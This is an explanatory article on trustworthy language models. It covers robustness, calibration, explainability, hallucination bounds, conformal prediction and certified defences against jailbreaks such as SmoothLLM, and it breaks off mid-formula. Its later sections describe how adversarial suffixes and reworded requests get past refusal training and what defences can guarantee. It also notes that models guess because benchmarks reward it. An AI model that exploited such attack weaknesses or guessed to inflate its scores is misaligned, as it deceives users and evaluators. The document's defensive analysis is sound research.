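# Trustworthy language and multimodal models: robustness, reliability and explainability

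## What it means for a language model to be trustworthy

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, estimating from the text so far which piece is likely to come next. People use language models to answer medical and legal questions and to write software. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. A model used this way is called an agent. A multimodal model takes in or produces images, sound or video as well as text.

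A model is trustworthy to the extent that people have good reason to rely on it. Three properties provide many of those reasons. Robustness means that the model keeps behaving well when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because somebody wants it to fail. Reliability means that the model consistently gives correct answers, with some warning when an answer may be wrong. Explainability means that people can find out why the model produced a given output.

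### How a language model works

The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or parts of words. In the notation of Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy LLMs*, a survey from ByteDance Research, the probability of a whole text is a product:

P(w) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given all the tokens before it. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so it trains the model to predict common errors in the text in the same way as facts.

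Post-training makes the pretrained model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to prompts, and the developer trains the model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues describe this as the standard procedure of 2023 and also list variants without the reward model. The rankings record people's preferences, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

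When somebody uses the finished model, it computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and a sampling rule picks one. The process then repeats with that token added to the text. A greedy rule always picks the most likely token. Other rules draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Liu and colleagues note that answers can also vary because of model updates, hidden operations on the provider's platform, and hardware details. Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language, image and video models, describes reasoning models as gaining ability from extra computation at the time of use.

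Images and sound enter through an encoder, a network that turns them into the same kind of numbers that the model uses for words. A typical image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, and an audio encoder does much the same with short slices of sound. The model then processes patches and words together in what Yang and colleagues call a shared latent space. Many models that produce pictures instead use diffusion, learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image.

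A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Each layer produces one list of them per token, often thousands of numbers long. Nobody assigned these numbers a meaning, but researchers can look for one with a linear probe. They collect the activations for many inputs with a known property, such as whether a statement is true or false, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is positive for one group and negative for the other. If the probe sorts new inputs correctly, the activations carry information about that property, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its answer.

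### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that evidence can support or count against. Trust can easily differ from trustworthiness because a fluent style or confident tone raises trust without lowering the error rate. In mid-2023, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat model, how many times Argentina had won the football World Cup. It said two, and when they asked whether it was sure, it replied that it was certain. Argentina had won its third title in December 2022. A user who took the second reply as confirmation would have trusted the answer more without having any better evidence that it was correct.

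Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trustworthy. Some hold that only a being with motives or goodwill can deserve trust, and that trust properly belongs with the people and institutions that build and oversee a model. Others hold that a machine can be trustworthy without being so in the way a person is, if it is reliable and has features people value, such as fairness and transparency. Little of the technical work depends on who is right. A hospital can ask whether its evidence justifies using a model for a particular job without settling this question. But it has to specify the job, because evidence that a model summarises letters well is poor evidence about how well it reads scans.

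### Lists of what trustworthiness comprises

One of the main lists of what makes an AI system trustworthy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, gives seven characteristics: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, which includes controlling harmful bias. Validity and reliability are a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and accountability and transparency bear on all the other characteristics. NIST expects trade-offs between the characteristics and leaves their resolution to the context of use. It also holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a reason not to use a single score that lets strength in one characteristic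 make up for weakness in another.

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to the notice on the framework, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction could affect the passages on fairness, but it does not mention robustness, reliability or explainability.

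Liu and colleagues also used seven headings, though different ones, which they divided into 29 subcategories. The headings are reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, social norms, and robustness. Reliability, for instance, covers misinformation, hallucination (a plausible but false statement that a model produces), inconsistency, miscalibration and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). They chose what to include by how many applications and people a failure would harm and by what the existing literature discussed, and they do not claim that the list is complete. They tested models on eight of the subcategories and found that those with more alignment training (post-training meant to bring behaviour into line with what people want) tended to do better overall, though unevenly across categories. The models they tested are now outdated,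 but MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI risk frameworks, reproduces the list in full.

These sources disagree most sharply about robustness. NIST treats robustness as contributing to validity and reliability, but places attacks on a system mostly under security and resilience. Liu and colleagues make robustness a separate category that covers both hostile prompts and changed conditions. Yang and colleagues define reliability as performing the intended functions "accurately, consistently, and robustly", so a model that is not robust cannot be reliable. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, instead make robustness the broader concept. Their working definition includes consistency, factual accuracy, safety and fairness whenever these must withstand a change of input or context, and they treat hallucination as partly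 a failure of robustness.

| Source | Robustness | Consistency and correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Contributes to "valid and reliable"; attacks fall mainly under "secure and resilient" | "Valid and reliable" | Paired with interpretability |
| Liu and colleagues | A separate category | Reliability | Shares a category with reasoning ability |
| Yang and colleagues | Part of reliability | Reliability | A separate topic of the survey |
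| Kumar and Mishra | The overall heading | Part of robustness | Outside the definition |

Some of these differences are only in vocabulary, but they affect what a buyer can learn from a claim that a model is "reliable". The claim covers the model's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions if the seller follows Yang and colleagues, but not if the seller follows Liu and colleagues. Kumar and Mishra complain that the lack of standard definitions makes studies hard to compare. Narrow definitions are safer because they let a model pass on one count and fail on another.

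### The three goals defined

For robustness, let f be the model, x an input, y the correct answer and L(f(x), y) the loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Average-case robustness concerns the expected loss when inputs come from a distribution Q that differs from the training data:

average-case loss = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Q might be the scans of a different hospital, or messages full of typing errors. Worst-case robustness concerns the largest loss that any allowed change to an input can bring about:

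worst-case loss at x = max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ in S(x)

S(x) is the set of allowed variants of x, for example all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a fixed amount. The mean of this quantity over many inputs gives a figure for the whole model.

Average-case and worst-case loss can differ greatly. Suppose that every patient note has 1,000 allowed rewordings and that the model fails on exactly one of them. If rewordings occur at random, the average-case loss is 0.1%. The worst-case loss is 100%, because an attacker who can search for the failing wording can make the model fail on every note. Attacks include jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides hostile instructions in material that the model processes for someone else.

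A low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss for any mixture of variants inside S(x), but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set. S(x) is hard to define for text because the formula makes sense only if y stays correct for every allowed variant, and a small edit can change the correct answer. Adding the word "no" can reverse a diagnosis, whereas a slight change in an image's brightness leaves it the same. Kumar and Mishra refer to output that stays "stable or correct" under a change, but stable output need not be correct, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly stable. Studies also differ in whether they report the loss itself or its increase over the ordinary level. By the second measure, a mediocre model counts as robust if it performs no worse on the altered inputs.

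One part of reliability is correctness over repeated runs. NIST borrows an engineering standard by which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval", and a single test run is weak evidence of that. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, but model A is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth, while model B has a 90% chance of being right on every question. Over ten independent runs, A answers 90% of the questions correctly every time, while B does so for only about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). A also fails on the same questions each time, so a user can learn to expect its failures. Small differences in phrasing can also change whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 300 + 200 × 190 and got 8,900, then asked it to show its steps and got the correct answer, 38,300.

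Calibration is the other part. A model is calibrated if its answers turn out right as often as its stated confidence implies:

P(answer is right | stated confidence = c) = c

A trustworthy model should be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is not enough by itself. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If confidence does separate them, the model can abstain (decline to answer) when it is unsure. Researchers can take the confidence from the model's own words or from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the two mostly agreed in the models they tested, but warned that both can be wrong at the same time.

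Explainability is the degree to which people can learn the actual causes of an output. An explanation is faithful if it reports those causes and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Neither implies the other, and Yang and colleagues treat evaluating faithfulness and evaluating plausibility as separate tasks. A language model can easily produce plausible explanations because its training text contains many of them. To test faithfulness, one can change the input feature that an explanation names as the cause and check whether the output changes, as it should if the explanation is faithful.

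NIST's account falls partly on each side of this distinction. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which suggests that explanations should be faithful. But it also states an assumption that people perceive risk when they cannot make sense of a system's output. An explanation that was merely convincing would change those perceptions as well as a faithful one, and would increase trust without making the system more trustworthy.

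### One model, three ways to fail

A model might take a chest scan and a short patient note and return a diagnosis, a confidence level and a reason. It could achieve any two of robustness, reliability and explainability without the third.

A model can be robust and reliable and still give false explanations. Suppose a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest images and clinical notes is accurate at every hospital that tries it, is not thrown off by reworded notes, repeats its answers and has well-calibrated confidence. It cites a shadow in the lower left lung as the reason for a diagnosis, but the diagnosis stays the same when radiologists mask that area. The model's output depends on a texture spread across both lungs, and the sentence about the shadow is a stock phrase from the reports in its training data. A doctor who checks the diagnosis by looking for the shadow is therefore not checking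 the evidence the model used.

Now suppose the model's reasons are faithful and it is right in 80% of runs, whether at its home hospital, at other hospitals or under any allowed change to the scan or note. This makes it robust, but it is still unreliable. Its errors are random, so a second run on the same patient may reverse the first, and it reports 99% confidence each time.

In the last version, the model gives steady, correct and well-calibrated answers at the hospital that supplied its training data. Its faithful explanation shows that it relies on a label that the bedside scanner prints in the corner of the image. Staff use that scanner for the sickest patients, so the label predicts pneumonia. Kumar and Mishra count such spurious correlations among the most significant causes of failure under changed conditions, and the model's diagnoses would become unreliable at a hospital whose scanner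 prints no label. The explanation does not make the model robust, but it gives staff a reason to use it only at the original hospital. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the model would simply be unreliable, and the hospital would overlook how well it works there.

### Kinds of evidence

Formally, the strongest justification the hospital could have for relying on such a model is a proof. A certificate is a proof that an output cannot change, or can change only with bounded probability, for any input within a stated set. It covers even the untested inputs in that set, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the set or show that the certified output is correct. Mathematics can also show that no method of a certain kind can succeed.

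One successful attack refutes a claim that a defence is secure, but a hundred failed attacks may show only that the attackers were weak. Tests of a defence are therefore stronger evidence when they include an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes approach to defeat it. Repeated trials can estimate how often a model fails, with a margin of error. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 1%, at 95% confidence, but this estimate applies only to cases like those tested and not to cases an attacker chooses.

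Inspecting a model's internals can reveal causes of its behavior that aren't apparent from its outputs. A probe can show that information is present in the model's activations, but to show that the model relies on it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. Studies with people measure both their trust in a model and the effects of that trust, such as whether doctors who see an explanation catch more of the model's mistakes or only accept more of its answers. Records from real use include failures that no test designer thought of. However, they rarely include failures that went unnoticed, and the number of successful uses is often unknown, so they are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does.

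Conceptual argument can show which conclusions follow from a given result, though it cannot establish how often a model fails. It can also show which conclusions need a further assumption, such as that the model will behave in use as it did in testing.

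## What can be proved about false answers and hostile inputs

Researchers have proved results about false answers to ordinary questions and about harmful answers to inputs designed to cause them. For false answers, one theorem sets a minimum error rate for a model that has only been pretrained, and a statistical method called conformal prediction sets a maximum error rate for a system that can leave out uncertain content. For hostile inputs, a technique called randomised smoothing gives robustness certificates, which need much stronger assumptions for text than for images.

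### A minimum rate of false statements

The main theorem on false answers gives a lower bound on how often a pretrained model produces falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, derived the bound. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature*. The theorem is based on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anybody can turn it into a classifier by counting as true every statement whose probability is above a chosen cutoff. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must produce many falsehoods.

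Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. Let p be the distribution of the training text and p̂ the distribution the model has learned. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors at all, which favours the model. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to false statements:

err = p̂(E)

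The classifier faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from p and half are false ones drawn from E with equal probability. It accepts a statement if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let T be the set of statements it accepts. It goes wrong when it rejects a valid statement or accepts a false one, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the probability of either mistake. Since each half of the test has weight 1/2,

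2·err_iiv = p(V outside T) + |E inside T| / |E|

Both terms on the right have an upper limit. Every false statement inside T has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the model gives all of them together at least |E inside T| / |E|:

|E inside T| / |E| ≤ p̂(E inside T)

For the other term, the training text contains only valid statements, so p(V outside T) equals 1 − p(T). Let δ be the gap between p̂(T) and p(T), ignoring its sign. Then p(V outside T) is at most 1 − p̂(T) + δ. The quantity 1 − p̂(T) is the probability the model gives to everything it rejects, whether false or valid. There are at most |V| rejected valid statements, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so

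p(V outside T) ≤ p̂(E outside T) + |V|/|E| + δ

Adding the two inequalities joins the false statements inside T to those outside it, which gives the whole of p̂(E). Rearranged, the result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration only at a single cutoff. It compares how often the model produces statements from T with how often they appear in the training text, and an auditor can estimate it by sampling from the model and the training text.

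Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose statements in T make up 60% of the training text but 70% of what the model produces. Multiplying the probabilities of those statements by a single factor slightly below 1, and rescaling the rest to match, would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, so δ = 0 for a model that is flexible enough to make the adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

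A toy example shows that the bound can be close to the model's real error rate. Suppose the only statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person whose date was missing from the training sample, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, so err_iiv = 1/2. T is empty, so δ = 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

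A classifier can also fail because the model has the wrong structure, even when the training text contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it errs at least half the time, however much text it trains on. They suggest a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since the model receives tokens and not letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and counted correctly. A better model can therefore remove errors of this kind, but it can't supply facts missing from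 the training text, such as a birthday that was never mentioned.

### Facts that appear once

To apply the bound to such missing facts, Kalai and colleagues consider questions that each have one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. The training data consist of N examples, each of which pairs a question with its answer or with "I don't know". If the data never answer a question, the trained model cannot depend on the answer, so we can treat the answer as drawn after training. The classifier's expected error on that question is then one half, whichever candidates it accepts. So 2·err_iiv is at least roughly the probability that a new example calls for an answer the training data never gave.

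Nobody can observe that probability directly, but there is a classic way to estimate it, which goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once estimates how much the data leave out. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr, and prove that with probability of at least 99%

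err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. In the paper's illustration, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training text mentions each one many times.

The correction for sample size is large unless N is very large. With a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, which would reduce the guaranteed 20% to less than 8%. With 100 million it is about 1.5 points. The rule "at least the share seen once" is therefore approximately right only for very large collections of facts. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that users ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training data, and that no fact helps to predict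 another. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where a fact can be stated in several ways or where the proportions differ. Patterns among the facts could lower error rates, because the model could then infer some answers it had never seen.

Under these assumptions, the theorem can hardly be improved. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On the remaining questions, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise guesses at random. This learner is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N.

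### What the bound leaves open

A language model can avoid all false statements without violating the bound. One that always replies "I don't know" does so because it is badly calibrated. In the birthday example, suppose the training text always gives the date, and count "I don't know" as a second valid statement. A model that always abstains puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training text, so δ = 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and abstains on everything else.

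People involved in the work have nevertheless interpreted it in opposite ways. OpenAI, in its research summary *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that models can abstain when uncertain. Co-author Santosh Vempala called them inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset" in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* in November 2026. The theorem supports Vempala if the model stays calibrated to its training text, as pretraining encourages it to, and OpenAI if later training can break that calibration by making the model abstain more often than the text does. Abstaining more often reduces coverage. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range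 of valid ones.

Some stronger claims that false answers are inevitable rest on a different kind of proof. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, … They define the true answer to question sᵢ as something other than model hᵢ's reply, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. Because this "truth" is constructed from the models' own replies, the proof does not show whether models must err on questions people actually ask, or how often they do.

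Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof doesn't establish this. It assigns question number k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so each model is still assigned only one question to fail on. Assigning infinitely many questions to each model would fix the proof.

Another proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that always answers yes or no to this question must be wrong infinitely often. If it were allowed to abstain, it could avoid errors entirely by running the program for a limited time, answering "yes" if the program stops, and otherwise declining to answer.

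### Paying models to abstain

A model can avoid false statements by abstaining, yet finished models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average whenever the search fails to settle the question.

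Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability c of being right expects

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and to abstain when it falls short.

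At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) If a model is 60% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6 and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better. Setting t = 0 gives the ordinary rule, while t = 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

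Kalai and colleagues also give an equivalent version that is easier to explain to a test-taker. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t points, and a wrong answer earns 0. At t = 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get 0.75 points for abstaining and an expected 0.6 for answering.

Earlier tests also penalised errors, but usually without stating the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues call a question that includes its scoring rule an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to choose between a model that abstains often and one that rarely does, and which ranks higher depends on a penalty they may disagree about. If the question includes the penalty, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini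 on ordinary accuracy, although GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. With open rubrics, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

They also tried a simple way of reducing false answers on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the question included no scoring rule, this reduced the number of wrong answers for every model but also the number of right ones, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected the method.

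The proof about the scoring rule concerns incentives. It does not guarantee that a model will respond to them well, because that requires an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right. A model that is 80% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time will answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The rule also does not determine what t should be. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm compared with a wrong load limit for a lift, so someone who knows the consequences of an error has to set the threshold.

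### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It relies on a count of the model's past mistakes instead of the model's own estimate of its confidence, so it works with any model, however badly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to diagnoses, and 99 patients whose true diagnoses doctors have confirmed. The model must not have trained on these patients. For each patient, the hospital computes a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. If the hospital will accept an error rate of 10%, it sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, q. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a score of at most q. If q is 0.85, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

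The reason for taking the 90th score is simple. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking of all 100. It falls among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100, and then the list contains the true diagnosis. In general, with n held-out cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position

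⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

With eight held-out cases and α = 0.1, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight, so the system would have to list every diagnosis.

The 90% is an average over both the possible choices of held-out patients and the kinds of patient. With 99 held-out patients, the rate that a particular hospital gets will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. The rate can also vary between kinds of patient. For example, the list could include the true diagnosis for every patient in an easy group that makes up 80% of cases, but for only half the patients in a hard group that makes up the other 20%. The overall rate would still be 90%, but it would badly mislead a doctor treating someone in the hard group.

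The same calculation can determine which claims to remove from a page of text, where a list of possible answers would make little sense. The system splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example by checking how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question several more times. For each of 99 held-out answers, people check the claims and record the highest score given to a false claim, or zero if every claim is true. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers, and the system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below it.

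Suppose an answer contains four claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. Any threshold from 0.6 upwards removes the false claim. A threshold of 0.7 keeps the first two claims but also removes the true claim at 0.3. The guarantee is that, with probability of at least 90%, the whole edited answer contains no false claims. Even an empty answer would satisfy this, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that much of the text remains. If the model often gives false claims high confidence, the threshold will be so high that most of the text is removed. The method applies abstention to individual claims instead of whole answers. The guarantee also depends on people having checked the held-out answers correctly.

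The guarantee of conformal prediction fails when new cases differ from the held-out ones, because a new score is then no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. If the hospital opens a clinic for rare diseases and 30% of its patients now have conditions absent from the original 99, the guarantee applies only to the other 70%. The system therefore includes the right diagnosis for at least 0.7 × 90% = 63% of all patients. Statisticians can correct for a change in the mix of patients if they know how much each kind's share has changed, but not for kinds of patient missing from the held-out data. Replacing the model also invalidates the old threshold, which must then be recomputed from new scores. An attacker can deliberately choose inputs unlike the held-out cases, so protection against attack requires a certificate.

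### Randomised smoothing for images

Randomised smoothing provides certificates for image classifiers. As Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, recount, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to derive a certificate from adding random noise to an image. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on the copies, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

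R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image.

The formula comes from working out how much the votes can change when an attacker shifts the image by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same distance and still overlaps heavily with the original, so the votes can't change much. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the shift does most damage to an ordinary classifier whose boundary between labels is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the probability of the winning label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend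 on how the network works or how the attacker searches.

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An attacker who spread a change of length 1.16 evenly over them would alter each by less than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The attacker could instead take one colour of one pixel from zero to full brightness. The certificate covers both changes, but not turning the picture slightly, which alters far more of the numbers.

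The defender has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises to about 1.9. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also tends to reduce p_A because the copies become harder to recognise.

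### Voting over altered prompts

Gaussian noise can't be added to words in this way, so defenders of language models change characters instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) devotes a chapter to SmoothLLM, which makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, another program judges which answers count as jailbroken, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The defence relies on the fragility of many jailbreaks. Some automated attacks add a string of characters to a harmful request, and a few changes often stop the string from working but leave the request clear enough for the model to refuse it.

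Let α be the probability that one altered copy of a hostile prompt gets a safe answer. The copies are independent, so the chance that at least half of them are safe is

Σ C(N, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. If N = 10 and α = 0.8, at least half the copies are safe 99.4% of the time. If α = 0.4, the figure is 37%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, so extra copies make matters worse when α is below one half. With 100 copies and α = 0.4, the defence succeeds only about 3% of the time.

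All the protection therefore depends on α. The original certificate assumed that the attacker's added string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of the string's characters have changed. The defender could then calculate α as the chance that the random changes alter at least k of those characters.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two models with 7 billion parameters each. They used 500 harmful requests and two kinds of attack, one that adds an optimised string and one that rewords the request in ordinary language. Success didn't drop to zero at any particular k. It decayed exponentially towards a floor. For the added-string attack on Llama 2, with characters swapped at random, the success rate after k changes was approximately

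0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The last term means that about 1.3% of attempts still succeeded no matter how many characters the defence changed. When the defence replaced a consecutive block of characters instead, the fitted success rate levelled off at about 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra accordingly relaxed the assumption. An attack string is (k, ε)-unstable if, once k or more of its characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability of at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives back a version of the original rule. The lower limit on α becomes

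α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k characters of the string change)

In one example, the attack string takes up 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random in each copy. On average, 10 of these changes fall in the string, and the probability that at least k = 8 do is 86%. With ε = 0.05, α is then at least 0.82, and with ten copies the defence succeeds at least 99.6% of the time.

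This relaxation makes the assumption more believable, but the certificate then depends on ε, which the defender estimates from known attacks. A new attack may be less fragile. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who can't see the random changes or adapt to them within a single use of the defence. They note that an attack that rewords the request needs a larger k than one that adds a string. This is expected, since the meaning of a reworded request survives a few misspellings.

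Averaging over attacks can also mislead. If 80% of attacks fail on every altered copy and 20% succeed on every one, the average α is 0.8. The formula gives 99.4% for a single attack with that α, but SmoothLLM stops only 80% of these attacks, and an adaptive attacker would look for the 20% that succeed. The image certificate is much stronger in this respect because it applies to every possible change within the radius.

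### Text certificates from 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, added a repair step to SmoothLLM. After altering each copy, their system corrects its spelling, paraphrases it or otherwise restores it to ordinary language, so that the model doesn't have to interpret garbled text. They prove that voting succeeds with probability of at least 1 − ε if

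α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

In this formula, ε is the permitted failure rate of the whole defence. For 99% success, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.98 with ten copies and 0.65 with 100. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact sum for ten copies shows that an α of about 0.78 achieves 99%.

The theorem holds for any defence that works by voting, but it doesn't establish that α is high enough for a given attack. To connect α to the amount of alteration, Lin and colleagues assume that the chance of refusal rises at least in proportion to the percentage of the prompt they disrupt. That may be true of fragile attack strings, but the proof doesn't show that it's true of an attack designed to survive both the disruption and the repair. The guarantee claimed in the title therefore depends on this assumption.

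Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid assumptions about attacks altogether. Their method hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, which classifies the request as one to refuse or one to answer using only the tokens that remain. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose the prompt has n tokens, the model sees k of them each time, and the attacker has changed r. A random selection misses all the changed tokens with probability

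ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

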